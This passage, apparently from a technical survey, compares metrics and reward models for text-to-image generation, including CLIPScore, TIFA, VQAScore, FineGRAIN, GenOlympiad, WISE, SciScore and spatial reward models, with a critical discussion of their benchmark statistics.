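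The test uses two main statistics. The ordering score is Spearman's correlation between the metric's scores and the number of errors along each path, with the sign set so that 100 is perfect. The separation score compares neighbouring nodes A and B using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over s of | F_A(s) − F_B(s) |

F_A(s) is the share of pictures in A that score s or less. If correct pictures score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and faulty ones score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.75, D is 0.67. If the two ranges don't overlap, D is 1.

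The graphs come in three kinds. For the first, Saxon and colleagues planned the errors and generated pictures to match. The second uses stock photographs. For the third, they generated many pictures from one prompt and labelled the errors that appeared. This third kind is closest to what a reward model has to judge. The table gives some of the ordering scores. ALIGNScore is CLIPScore with a different pair of encoders, and DSG is Davidsonian Scene Graph.

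| Metric (judge) | Planned errors | Photographs | Generators' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| ALIGNScore | 77.6 | 70.2 | 62.6 |
| TIFA (mPLUG-Owl) | 72.6 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| TIFA (InstructBLIP) | 80.2 | 65.1 | 71.6 |
| TIFA (GPT-4V) | 83.6 | 61.6 | 69.5 |
| DSG (mPLUG-Owl) | 74.6 | 65.3 | 58.4 |
| DSG (InstructBLIP) | 85.1 | 70.7 | 62.0 |
| DSG (GPT-4V) | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 |

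Question-based metrics did best on planned errors, which are probably more obvious. On the generators' own errors, only four of the 14 combinations of question method and judge beat CLIPScore. The best combination beat CLIPScore by 3.7 points but needed roughly a million times as much computation.

CLIPScore had a larger lead on separation. It scored 90.3 on the generators' own errors, and no question-based metric scored above 80.5. This is weak evidence, though, because D ignores direction, so a metric that reliably scored faulty pictures higher would also get a high D. The nodes are also small, with 3.4 pictures on average. With three pictures in each of two nodes, random scores give an average D of 0.57 if no two scores are equal. CLIPScore almost never produces equal scores, but metrics that count right answers often do.

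Saxon and colleagues point out that the ordering score has the opposite bias. If four pictures have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a perfect correlation, but scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 give only 0.95. CLIPScore matched most question-based metrics despite this bias, so the ordering result is the more convincing of the two.

### Whether newer judges change the result

The judges in T2IScoreScore were mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA 1.5, BLIP, InstructBLIP, Fuyu and GPT-4V, all from 2023 or earlier. Saxon and colleagues expected better VLMs to help but reported diminishing returns, saying that replacing mPLUG-Owl with GPT-4V improved ordering by less than 1% on the generators' own errors. Their table instead shows gains of 1.3 points for TIFA and 14.6 points for Davidsonian Scene Graph, so the choice of judge mattered a great deal for Davidsonian Scene Graph.

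Wiles and colleagues' results also suggest that a better judge improves accuracy. Replacing PaLI with Gemini Flash raised Gecko's pairwise accuracy from 74.6% to 78.8% on the prompts in the table above, and from 62.1% to 72.2% on a second set drawn from older collections. Question design mattered too. With PaLI as the judge for both, Gecko was 21 points more accurate than TIFA on the first set.

Leiter and colleagues tested harder distinctions, using 280 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as which finger is red. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt, and one person removed every picture that didn't fit its prompt, which left about 23,800. A metric was right if it scored a matching picture above one made for the other prompt, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIPScore, ALIGNScore, PickScore and a similar BLIP-2 score were right at most 70% of the time on average.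 VQAScore was right at least 85% of the time with its usual open model and about 92% with GPT-4o. Human annotators reached about 97%.

B-VQA, which splits a prompt into questions for the older BLIP model, did no better than the similarity scores, and it did worse than guessing on spatial relations. The gap between question-based and similarity metrics shrank when they had to choose between two prompts for one picture. The BLIP-2 similarity score was right about 85% of the time on this task. Such tests can therefore make similarity look better than it would be as a reward.

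These pictures differ from those in T2IScoreScore, and their categories were chosen because they are difficult for generators. CLIPScore may still be competitive on the errors of older generators, which often left out whole objects.

### Twelve metrics on eight kinds of prompt

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 metrics with human ratings of 2,400 pictures. Five use questions: VQAScore, TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph, B-VQA and DA Score, which uses questions about each object and its attributes. Another five are CLIPScore, a BLIP-2 score, PickScore, HPS and ImageReward. The last two, CLIP-IQA and Aesthetic Score, rate the picture without using the prompt. The table gives Spearman correlations for the best metric in each category and for two of the most common metrics.

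| Category | Best metric | Its correlation | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score | 0.772 | 0.678 | 0.282 |
| Shape | ImageReward | 0.520 | 0.405 | 0.291 |
| Texture | ImageReward | 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.535 |
| Position in the picture (2D) | VQAScore | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.369 |
| Position in depth (3D) | Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.427 | 0.339 | 0.315 |
| Actions and other relations | HPS | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.439 |
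| Number of objects | TIFA | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.223 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.276 |

No metric was best in every category. Kasaei and colleagues conclude that question-based metrics are not uniformly better than "embedding-based" ones, which are sometimes stronger. But the embedding-based metrics that came first were ImageReward and HPS, both trained on human preferences. Plain similarity never came first, and VQAScore beat CLIPScore in all eight categories.

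Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. If the pictures are spread evenly, each category has 300, so a correlation of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.1. In the 3D category, Davidsonian Scene Graph's 0.427 is effectively tied with the 0.416 of both HPS and the BLIP-2 score. The pictures also all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and four methods from the same period.

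The distribution of scores may be a bigger problem for reward models, because the question-based scores often clustered near 1. If eight of ten candidates score 0.99, the metric gives little help in choosing among them, even if its correlation over a more varied set is high.

### Shortcuts in the questions

A question-based metric should depend on both the picture and the prompt. *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIPScore, TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and VPEval do. VPEval generates a small program that calls detectors, a text reader and a question-answering model.

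The expected answers were very predictable. For COCO captions, "yes" was the right answer to 99.7% of TIFA's yes/no questions and to all of Davidsonian Scene Graph's, so a program that always answered "yes" would give every picture a perfect Davidsonian Scene Graph score. In TIFA's multiple-choice questions, the first option was right 94% of the time. Question-answering models already tend to favour "yes" and the first option, so a high score may partly reflect that bias.

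Ross and colleagues then disabled parts of each metric:

- When they replaced each picture with a random one, scores fell sharply for all four metrics.
- When they shuffled the words in the questions or captions, scores also fell, though CLIPScore's fell least.
- When a language model answered the questions without any picture, the average score was only slightly lower than with the picture.

They take the last result as a sign that the visual part may not be strictly necessary, but a reward model needs it. A judge without the picture gives every candidate for a prompt the same score, so it can't rank them, however high its average. The test with random pictures does show that the metrics use visual information, but a completely unrelated picture is the easiest kind of error to notice.

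The same caution applies to their finding that, on COCO, prompts that produced more questions got lower scores, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.97. Candidates for one prompt are all scored on the same questions, so this can't change their order, but it does make scores for different prompts hard to compare. Some of the lost points must come from bad questions or wrong answers, rather than from generators failing on long prompts, because real photographs paired with their own captions also had a correlation of −0.93.

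### FineGRAIN and 27 ways to fail

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested VLM judges on 27 failure modes, including wrong counts, swapped colours, unreadable text, impossible physics and deformed hands. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each mode, generated pictures with five models, and had a person mark whether each picture contained the failure.

Their judge uses a language model, Llama 3, to turn the prompt into an open question such as "How many apples are there?" A VLM, Molmo, answers the question from the picture, and Llama 3 then compares the answer with the prompt to decide whether the picture fails. The VLM normally gets only the question, because Hayes and colleagues found that for some failure modes the VLM was more likely to confirm the prompt when it was shown the prompt. VQAScore, by contrast, always includes the prompt in its question.

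On prompts that some generators got right and others got wrong, FineGRAIN agreed with the human labels 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore with a pass mark of 0.9. Its agreement was highest on colour binding, at 84%, and lowest on text in the picture, at less than 30%.

Hayes and colleagues describe FineGRAIN as nearly human on counting and long text. In their main comparison, however, the human marker failed every picture from all five generators in both categories. A judge that rejected everything would have matched the marker perfectly, so those results are weak evidence that FineGRAIN can recognise a correct count. Over all 27 categories, only a third of the pictures passed, so rejecting everything would agree with people about 67% of the time. In a separate comparison, Molmo, InternVL3 and Pixtral reached 74% to 77%, a modest improvement on that baseline if they judged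 the same mix of pictures.

One example prompt asks for a person hitting a drum with sand on it. The implicit constraint is that the sand flies up, and only one of the five pictures meets it. CLIPScore ranked that picture last and VQAScore ranked it third, while FineGRAIN passed it and failed the other four.

### Which errors each family catches

Similarity is most reliable when the subject or setting is plainly wrong, but it is poor at colour binding, counting and negation. In a test by Leiter and colleagues that included prompts such as "a person and no car", similarity scores chose correctly between two pictures less than 59% of the time. *TIT-Score* (2025) found that neither CLIPScore nor PickScore was reliably better than chance on long prompts, and CLIP cuts off anything after 77 tokens.

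Question-based metrics are much better than similarity at detecting missing objects and wrong attributes, and with a good judge they can also handle many spatial relations. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tested how well four open VLMs agreed with human labels on whether images had the right spatial order. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.47 for LLaVA-Critic-R1 to 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B, although the two models are about the same size. Results for one judge therefore don't carry over to another.

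Small visual details remain difficult even for newer judges. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.87 between Gemini 3 Flash and human labels. Agreement was closest where the main errors were missing attributes, and weaker on lettering and fine layout. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on whether a picture fits its prompt, but it penalized unreadable text and visual glitches too little. Every open metric that Leiter and colleagues tested was wrong in at least 24% of cases involving body parts.

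The best recent judges can agree with people on average scores almost as well as people agree with each other. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), where generators combine several reference pictures, GPT-5's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.80 between people. Judges' answers to individual questions are less reliable. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests a similar task, compared judges with people on 5,924 yes/no questions, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 each agreed with people about 85% of the time. At that rate, a judge whose mistakes were independent would get all six atoms of the mug prompt right only 38% of the time.

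## How can a scorer check conditions that the prompt does not state?

*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt "A rubber duck and a metal ball in a water tank". Splitting it into atoms gives a duck, a ball, their materials, a tank, water and the relation "in". An image of a solid metal ball floating beside the duck passes all of those checks, although the ball should sink. The prompt doesn't mention floating or sinking, so a method that only turns the prompt's words into questions can't produce a question about whether the ball sinks. The scorer first needs a description of what must be true in the scene. A person can write that description in advance, a language model can infer it, or training can build the knowledge into the reward model.

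Lin's VQAScore puts the whole prompt into one question, so the VLM could in principle take buoyancy into account before outputting "Yes" or "No". But Sun and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed less well with human ratings than scores based on questions written from the prompt's implied meaning.

The same gap can occur in training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-CoG*, want a generator to handle prompts such as "the longest river in the world" by rewriting them before drawing. If R is the score of a finished picture, the reward for rewriting is

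R(picture from the rewritten prompt) − R(picture from the original prompt)

The reward R combines a general preference score with detector checks on the objects, counts, colours and positions that a language model extracted from the prompt's words. Only the preference score could depend on which river appears, so a rewrite that names the wrong river could score as high as one that names the right river.

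Some details are too uncertain to count as requirements. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a detail is useful for testing inference. A detail qualifies if the prompt's words don't already name it, a literal picture wouldn't show it anyway, and most adults would confidently infer it. For example, "a kettle with a scorched base" names the burn marks, while a kettle left on the stove only implies them.

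### Five kinds of implicit constraint

The Mother's Day prompt in the table comes from *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of world knowledge. The dice, grid and bicycle examples come from GenOlympiad.

| Kind | What the prompt asks for | What has to be true | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 23 dice that sum to 131 | The faces fall seven pips short of all sixes | Calculate |
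| Physical | A duck and a steel ball at rest in a large tank | The duck floats and the ball lies on the bottom | Apply physical laws |
| Knowledge-based | The plant often given on Mother's Day | The plant is a carnation | Look up the custom |
| Symbolic | A grid from Conway's Game of Life after four steps | Each cell is in the state that the game's rules produce | Run the rules |
| Geometric | A bicycle half outside the frame but whole in a puddle's reflection | The reflection lines up with the visible half | Construct the lines of sight |

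Many prompts mix these kinds. For example, WISE includes a prompt for the Statue of Liberty at 10 pm Dubai time. A scorer has to know that New York is eight or nine hours behind Dubai, depending on the season, work out that it is early afternoon there, and conclude that the image should show daylight. A mistake at any of these steps can give it the wrong criterion.

### How GenOlympiad checks a picture

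GenOlympiad, published in October 2026, sorts its 801 prompts into nine axes: quantity and precision, hidden computation, physical consistency, spatial and 3D reasoning, readable text, symbolic systems, consistency between distant parts of a picture, instructions that contradict common sense, and world knowledge. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, proposed about 1,600 tasks based on human-written examples, and Hu and colleagues removed the weak and easy ones. Their instructions required each expected answer to include at least one element that the prompt does not state.

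Every prompt has its own evaluation program, which Claude Opus 5 also wrote. It works in three stages:

1. A VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice and whether their top faces are visible. A single failure gives the picture a score of zero.
2. For 557 of the tasks, the program then gathers evidence by drawing on the picture. To count caps, it draws a box around each one and asks the VLM whether the box really contains a cap. For the compass, it extends the needle into a long line and outlines the sun. If the VLM finds that a box or line is misplaced, the program tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.
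3. The program records the positions and readings in a file, and ordinary Python code uses them to decide each hard question, such as whether the needle's line meets the sun.

Hu and colleagues call the second stage grounding. The VLM reports only what is visible, one fact at a time, and the code does all the arithmetic. The step that proposes boxes never receives the expected number of objects, because that number would reveal the answer.

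Each task has 2.2 hard questions on average. The strict score requires a correct answer to all of them, while the relaxed score gives partial credit, with a different weight for each question.

### Checking the 23 dice

The two hard questions for the dice prompt are whether there are 23 dice and whether they sum to 131. Sixteen sixes and seven fives satisfy both, because 16 × 6 + 7 × 5 = 131. So do 21 sixes, a four and a one. If we treat the dice as distinguishable, there are about 1.56 million valid combinations of faces. The program accepts them all, whereas a comparison with one reference picture would favour one of them. Even so, random faces on 23 dice would give the right total only about twice in a trillion attempts.

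A picture with 17 sixes and 6 fives has the right number of dice, but they total 132 instead of 131. Its strict score is zero, and its relaxed score is the weight of the counting question. A picture with 21 sixes and 1 five has the right total but only 22 dice instead of 23, so its relaxed score is the weight of the question about the total.

Checking the sum also requires very accurate readings. If the VLM read each face with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would read all 23 faces correctly only 79% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the program would reject a correct picture.

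### What grounding improves and what it costs

Hu and colleagues had three people answer each of 365 questions from the programs. On 117 hard questions that needed grounding, the VLM's direct answers matched the human answers 68.4% of the time. With boxes and lines, agreement rose to 91.5%.

The system agreed with people on 95.3% of all 365 questions. It rejected 13 of the 187 answers that people passed and accepted 4 of the 178 that people failed. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.6 changed few of the results.

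These figures measure the VLM's perception but not whether the criteria are right. The annotators answered the same questions as the VLM, and the same code turned both sets of answers into results. If the code for the dice task mistakenly required a total of 132, it would fail correct pictures with either set of answers, and agreement could still be perfect.

Grounding also takes a lot of compute. The system needs 59.5 VLM reads per picture on average, so best-of-n selection with fifty candidates would take about 3,000 reads for each prompt, compared with fifty for VQAScore.

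Sometimes grounding fails altogether, for example because objects are tiny or overlap too much. Hu and colleagues then leave the task out of the average. This avoids an unreliable score, but grounding fails more often with weaker generators, with a Spearman correlation of −0.92 between a generator's grounding failure rate and its strict score. Different generators' averages therefore cover different sets of tasks, and weak generators may look better than they are if the excluded pictures are mostly bad. Excluding pictures is also harder for a reward model, which has to handle every candidate. Giving ungrounded pictures a score of zero would penalise correct pictures of crowded scenes.

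### GenOlympiad scores

GPT-4.1 rated the pictures' aesthetic quality from 0 to 10.

| Model | Aesthetic score | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (writes code) | 4.61 | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (writes code) | 4.61 | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 5.08 | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 4.62 | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 5.51 | 14.9 | 29.6 |

GPT-6 Astra could search the web for facts before writing a web page that drew the scene. It did best on readable text (65.4) and hidden computation (58.4), which code can handle exactly, and worst on physical consistency (25.6). Its pictures were less attractive than those of Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5, but about as attractive as Seedream's.

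The ranking of the image models depends partly on how Hu and colleagues chose the prompts. They kept tasks that were difficult for five models, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, which probably lowered those models' scores. Nano Banana Pro was not one of the five, so the scores may exaggerate its lead over Nano Banana 2, which scored 12.4.

In a second run of GPT-Image-2.5, the overall strict score barely changed, from 14.9 to 14.2, but scores on single axes moved by up to seven points. The drop of about six points in spatial reasoning after prompt rewriting could therefore be due to chance. The same image model scored 33.0 overall when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, a gain much larger than the difference between runs. It scored only 15.1 with PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built for rewriting prompts. Rewriting probably helps mainly when the rewriter can work out the missing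 answer.

### Writing the answer in advance

WISE relies on written explanations instead of programs. Niu and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts that mostly avoid naming their subject, and attached to each an explanation of the knowledge needed to draw it. GPT-4o receives the picture, the prompt and the explanation. It gives 0 to 2 points each for consistency with the prompt (C), realism (R) and aesthetic quality (A), which are combined as

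WiScore = (0.7C + 0.2R + 0.1A) / 2

The explanation leaves the judge little to infer, but averaging the scores allows visual quality to compensate for a wrong answer. A flawless photograph of roses for the Mother's Day prompt scores zero for consistency but 0.30 overall, close to Stable Diffusion 1.5's average of 0.32 on the whole benchmark.

Qwen-Image scored 0.62 on the original prompts and 0.88 after GPT-4o used the explanations to rewrite them as direct descriptions, such as "Carnation", so much of the difficulty had been in working out what to draw. Rewriting helped more with cultural knowledge than with physics. In a separate analysis of prompts that had been difficult for generators, 43% of the cultural prompts were still difficult after rewriting, compared with 85% of the physics prompts. Most generators can draw a carnation when the prompt names it, but they often fail to draw a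 physical state even when the prompt describes it.

WISE may not separate the best systems for much longer. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports a score of 0.89 for a system built on Qwen-Image. Scores also depend on the judge. Niu and colleagues found that Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.62 to 0.57 with one newer judge and to 0.50 with another, although the ranking of generators hardly changed.

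RISEBench (*Envisioning Beyond the Pixels*, 2025) applies the same idea to image edits that require reasoning, such as showing how fruit rots or how ice cream melts in the sun. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded it from 360 to 1,000 cases as RISEBench++. Each case includes a written description of the right result or, where a description would be clumsy, a reference image. VLM judges give separate scores from 1 to 5 for carrying out the instruction, preserving the rest of the picture and producing a plausible image. An edit succeeds only if it gets full marks on all three.

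GPT-Image-2.5 did best, with 56.6% of edits successful overall but only 27.0% on logic tasks. Because success requires full marks, the result depends on the least reliable judgement, which is plausibility. In a test with 200 pictures, the Spearman correlation between the chosen judges' scores and human scores was 0.84 for following the instruction, 0.61 for preservation and 0.41 for plausibility.

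Yang and colleagues also tested having another model infer the answer before the editor starts. FLUX.2 Klein 9B alone succeeded on 12.9% of cases. When GPT-5.1 first worked out the desired result and wrote it as an explicit instruction, the same editor succeeded on 40.5%. On logic tasks, its success rate rose only from 0.5% to 14.0%, and adding tools for exact calculation and drawing raised it to 32.0%.

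### Having a language model write the criteria

People can't write an explanation for every prompt that a reward model might receive. Sun and colleagues therefore have a language model write questions and marking criteria, using the prompt and a statement of its implied meaning. A VLM then describes the picture, answers the questions and gives a score for each. *R2I-Bench* (2025) also uses questions specific to each prompt, which experts checked for all 3,068 prompts.

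Sun and colleagues compared question writers using the same pictures and the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, to answer the questions, which isolates the effect of the criteria. The table shows agreement with human ratings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model that wrote the questions | Unnamed people, places and objects | Science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
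| GPT-5.1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions worked best for prompts that refer to something without naming it, such as the team that lifted the 2022 World Cup, and worst for science prompts. Each category had only 160 pictures, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a better VLM can't fully make up for questions about the wrong thing. Sun and colleagues used these same ratings to choose which model wrote the questions for each category, so their final agreement figures are probably slightly too high.

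### SciScore: learning the implied answer

SciScore doesn't write out any criteria. It is a fine-tuned CLIP model, so its score is still a scaled cosine between a picture vector and a text vector. Li, Chai and colleagues, in *Science-T2I*, trained it on 16 kinds of scientific phenomena, including buoyancy, rust, melting and ripeness. GPT-4o wrote three versions of each prompt:

- The implicit prompt requires an inference, as in "an unripe apple".
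- The explicit prompt states the result: "a green apple".
- The superficial prompt misses the inference: "a red apple".

Image generators then drew the explicit and superficial versions, and experts checked the data. The collection has more than 20,000 image pairs and 9,000 prompts.

Write c_i, c_e and c_s for the implicit, explicit and superficial prompts, and x_e and x_s for the two pictures. The main loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for preference pairs:

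L₁ = −log σ( r(x_e, c_i) − r(x_s, c_i) )

It falls as the green apple scores higher than the red one for "an unripe apple". A second loss trains the model to match each picture with its own description:

L₂ = −log σ( r(x_e, c_e) − r(x_e, c_s) ) − log σ( r(x_s, c_s) − r(x_s, c_e) )

The total is L₁ + 0.25 · L₂. The second term is meant to make the image encoder more sensitive to small visual details. On two test sets, each judge received an implicit prompt and chose between two pictures.

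| Judge | Simple scenes (% correct) | More varied scenes (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, before fine-tuning | 54.7 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning in steps | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| Ten people with science or engineering degrees | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| SciScore | 93.1 | 91.2 |

SciScore beat the human experts, but that does not mean it understands science better in general. The simple test matches the style of the training data, and the harder one mainly varies the setting. SciScore trained on thousands of examples of the distinctions being tested, which the experts did not have. The results show that a cosine score can learn specific implied facts without the compute needed for a reasoning step on each picture. They are weak evidence about phenomena outside the training set, and SciScore cannot calculate an answer such as the total of 23 dice.

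Li and colleagues also used SciScore to train the generator FLUX.1-dev. Before training, the generator's average score in simple scenes was 23.56 with implicit prompts and 32.85 with explicit prompts. Fine-tuning on the correct pictures raised the implicit-prompt score to 30.00, and further training with SciScore as the reward raised it to 31.18, closing 82% of the gap in total. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, and the scores were computed with SciScore, the same model used as the reward.

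### Wrong criteria and prompts with several readings

A wrong criterion can do more harm than a misread picture. Reading a picture again may correct a random error, but a wrong criterion applies to every candidate. If a scorer's criterion for the Mother's Day prompt is "roses", best-of-n selection will favour roses over carnations, and a larger batch makes the wrong choice more likely because it is more likely to contain a rose.

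Such errors are easier to find when the criterion is a sentence or a line of code. In WISE or GenOlympiad, someone can correct the entry and rescore the pictures, whereas in SciScore the same error is spread through the network's weights. The apple example is simplified, since some varieties are green when ripe. A model that learned only to associate "unripe" with green would accept a ripe Granny Smith as unripe, and fixing that would require new training pairs.

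Other prompts have no single right answer. A generator could draw the duck and the metal ball in a tank so small that the ball rests on the duck and holds it underwater. This image satisfies the prompt but would fail a criterion that ducks float. Sun and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompt to specify separate starting positions, a large tank, still water and a stable final state. WISE removed prompts with several equally plausible answers, but some ambiguity may remain. For example, it gives an image of a burning candle in outer space no credit for consistency, because there is no oxygen, but a user picturing the inside of a space station would reasonably expect a flame.

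Benchmark designers can rewrite or drop ambiguous prompts, but a reward model has to score images for whatever prompts it receives. One option is to list the conditions for each plausible reading separately and use the score of the reading that best fits the image. An image would then need to meet all the conditions of only one reading. This would accept both arrangements of the duck and the ball, but it could reward a generator for always choosing the easiest reading.

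The prompt can also cancel a usual condition. One GenOlympiad task describes a novelty compass whose red needle points south, so a scorer that required it to point north would reject the correct picture. For edits that deliberately contradict reality, Yang and colleagues tell the plausibility judge not to penalise broken physical laws.

Newer reward models infer their criteria while scoring. *Think Before You Score* (2026) has its model write a checklist that includes necessary implicit requirements. This works for any prompt, but nobody checks the list before it affects the score. *Gen-Searcher* (2026), which trains a model to search for information before generating an image, instructs one of its judges to list the hard constraints before scoring. If the judge can't identify them, it must still list its best guess and give a score. GenOlympiad instead withholds a task when it can't establish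 the evidence.

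## How can consistency across regions, images and frames be scored?

A correct criterion is of little use if the scorer can't compare the parts of the picture it involves. Suppose a picture shows two lampposts on flat ground in low sunlight. The left post's shadow runs straight left, and the right post's runs straight right. Either half could be an ordinary photograph, but the sun could not cast both shadows at once.

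Suppose a scorer rates each half separately and adds the ratings. The left half gets a rating of *a* if its shadow runs left and *b* if it runs right. The right half gets *c* or *d* for the same two directions.

| Left post's shadow | Right post's shadow | Possible? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs left | runs left | yes | a + c |
| runs right | runs right | yes | b + d |
| runs left | runs right | no | a + d |
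| runs right | runs left | no | b + c |

The scores of the two possible pictures add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores of the two impossible ones. So no choice of numbers can put both possible pictures above both impossible ones. Neither half contains the fault, so the scorer has to work out the direction of each shadow and compare the two.

### Two reward models for layout

Two reward models for layout have confusingly similar names. *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of separate models that locates objects and then reasons about their positions. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SpatialScore, a single network trained on pairs of pictures from a dataset called SpatialReward-Dataset.

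SpatialReward starts with a fine-tuned VLM that turns the prompt into a list of things the picture must contain and things it must not. Detectors then check each item. If the prompt asks for N objects and the detector finds N̂, the score for the count is

exp( −| N̂ − N | )

so one mug too many earns 0.37 instead of 1. The score for depth has the same form. A network estimates how far away each object is, and the score falls as an object's rank by distance departs from the required rank. Another network estimates which way an object faces. Finally, a second VLM receives the boxes and these scores, reasons step by step about each relation, and outputs a score for it. The total adds the scores for required relations and subtracts those for forbidden ones.

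The depth and orientation checks handle some effects of perspective, but SpatialReward has no specific check for occlusion. If the mugs hide most of the kettle, the detector may miss it, and the picture may get a lower score even though the kettle is there.

SpatialScore judges spatial relations without boxes or depth estimates. To build its training data, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5 write prompts with several spatial relations and then change one or more of them. For example, one prompt puts a frying pan on a stove's left burner and a kettle on the right, and the altered prompt swaps them. The same generator drew both images in a pair, so the model couldn't pick the correct one by recognizing a generator's style. People removed pairs in which the first image broke its prompt or the second didn't show the change. Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on more than 80,000 pairs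 with the Bradley–Terry loss.

SpatialScore therefore has to learn perspective and occlusion from examples, such as a glass behind a bowl. Tang and colleagues show a case where GenEval's detector fails because of occlusion but recent VLMs answer correctly. However, they report SpatialScore's accuracy by the number of changed relations, not by whether objects overlap.

| | SpatialReward | SpatialScore |
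|---|---|---|
| Design | Prompt parser, detectors, then a VLM | One VLM trained on preference pairs |
| Accuracy test | Judge 500 pictures as right or wrong | Choose the better picture in 365 pairs |
| Accuracy | 79% | 95.8% |
| Closest rival in that test | VisionReward, 74% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev on GenEval, before and after training | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.65 → 0.78 |

The two accuracies are not comparable, because choosing between two pictures is a different task from judging one against a fixed pass mark. SpatialScore beat Gemini by two or three pairs, and its test pairs came from the same three generators and nearly the same procedure as its training pairs. It beat older reward models by far more. HPSv3 chose correctly 65.2% of the time, and PickScore did so 50.9% of the time, which is about the same as guessing.

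SpatialReward's test used the same pass mark of 0.8 for every scorer, although their scores have different scales. Spearman's correlation with human judgments, a fairer comparison, was 0.63 for SpatialReward, 0.55 for VisionReward and 0.42 for CLIPScore.

Both reward models also improved generators. Training with SpatialReward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval from 0.67 to 0.95. Some of that gain may come from the reward's similarity to the test, since both locate objects with a detector and use CLIP to classify the colour of a cropped object. On Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark, which adds orientation, depth and text placement, the generator's score rose from 0.23 to 0.42. Its score for depth relations rose from 0.36 to 0.55, but its orientation score reached only 0.26.

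Zhou and colleagues also tested SpatialReward with parts removed. Without the detectors, the GenEval score fell from 95.2 to 70.3. Without step-by-step reasoning, it fell only to 94.2, but the score on their own benchmark fell from 37.1 to 27.9. GenEval's simple prompts probably need little reasoning about relations.

The most useful evidence for SpatialScore comes from benchmarks that use other models as judges. On UniGenBench++, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, training FLUX.1-dev with SpatialScore as the reward raised its score for three-dimensional layout from 0.67 to 0.77 on short prompts and from 0.74 to 0.80 on long ones. Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, improved from 0.85 to 0.92 on short prompts. When FLUX.1-dev was instead trained with GenEval's detector rules as the reward, its score for two-dimensional layout on long prompts fell from 0.82 to 0.45. GenEval's prompts are short templates,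 so the training prompts may have contributed as much to this drop as the detector did.

Neither paper tests the other's reward model, and their GenEval scores for the untrained FLUX.1-dev differ by 0.11, so it isn't clear which reward model is better. SpatialReward's boxes and partial scores make it easier to trace a bad score to its cause, while SpatialScore runs only one network per picture.

### Why similar pictures are not always consistent

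Some tasks require several pictures of the same subject, such as one dog in four scenes of a story. The obvious score, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two whole pictures, also rewards similarities unrelated to the dog.

Suppose, as a simplification, that an image's embedding is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, for the dog's identity, its pose and the background. A picture of the same dog with a new pose and background shares one vector with the reference image, so the cosine is 1/3. A picture of a different dog with the same pose and background shares two, so the cosine is 2/3. The wrong dog scores twice as high as the right one, and an exact copy of the reference scores 1 even though it doesn't advance the story.

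*RefVNLI* (2025) uses video to train a scorer to ignore differences such as pose. Two frames from one scene usually show the same dog in different poses, so they form a matching pair, while frames of different dogs form non-matching pairs. To make the scorer sensitive to small changes in identity, *RefVNLI* also uses an image model to repaint 30% to 50% of the subject in some pictures, leaving everything else unchanged. The scorer is trained to reject these pictures because the subject's face or pattern is wrong, even though the pose and background are right.

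The same scorer, a fine-tuned VLM with 3 billion parameters, also judges whether the picture fits the prompt. It receives the reference, the prompt and the new picture, and outputs a judgment about the prompt, then one about the subject. Training on both tasks helped. On pictures of people, the joint model recognised the right subject with an AUROC of 86.0, compared with 71.2 for a version trained only on subject recognition.

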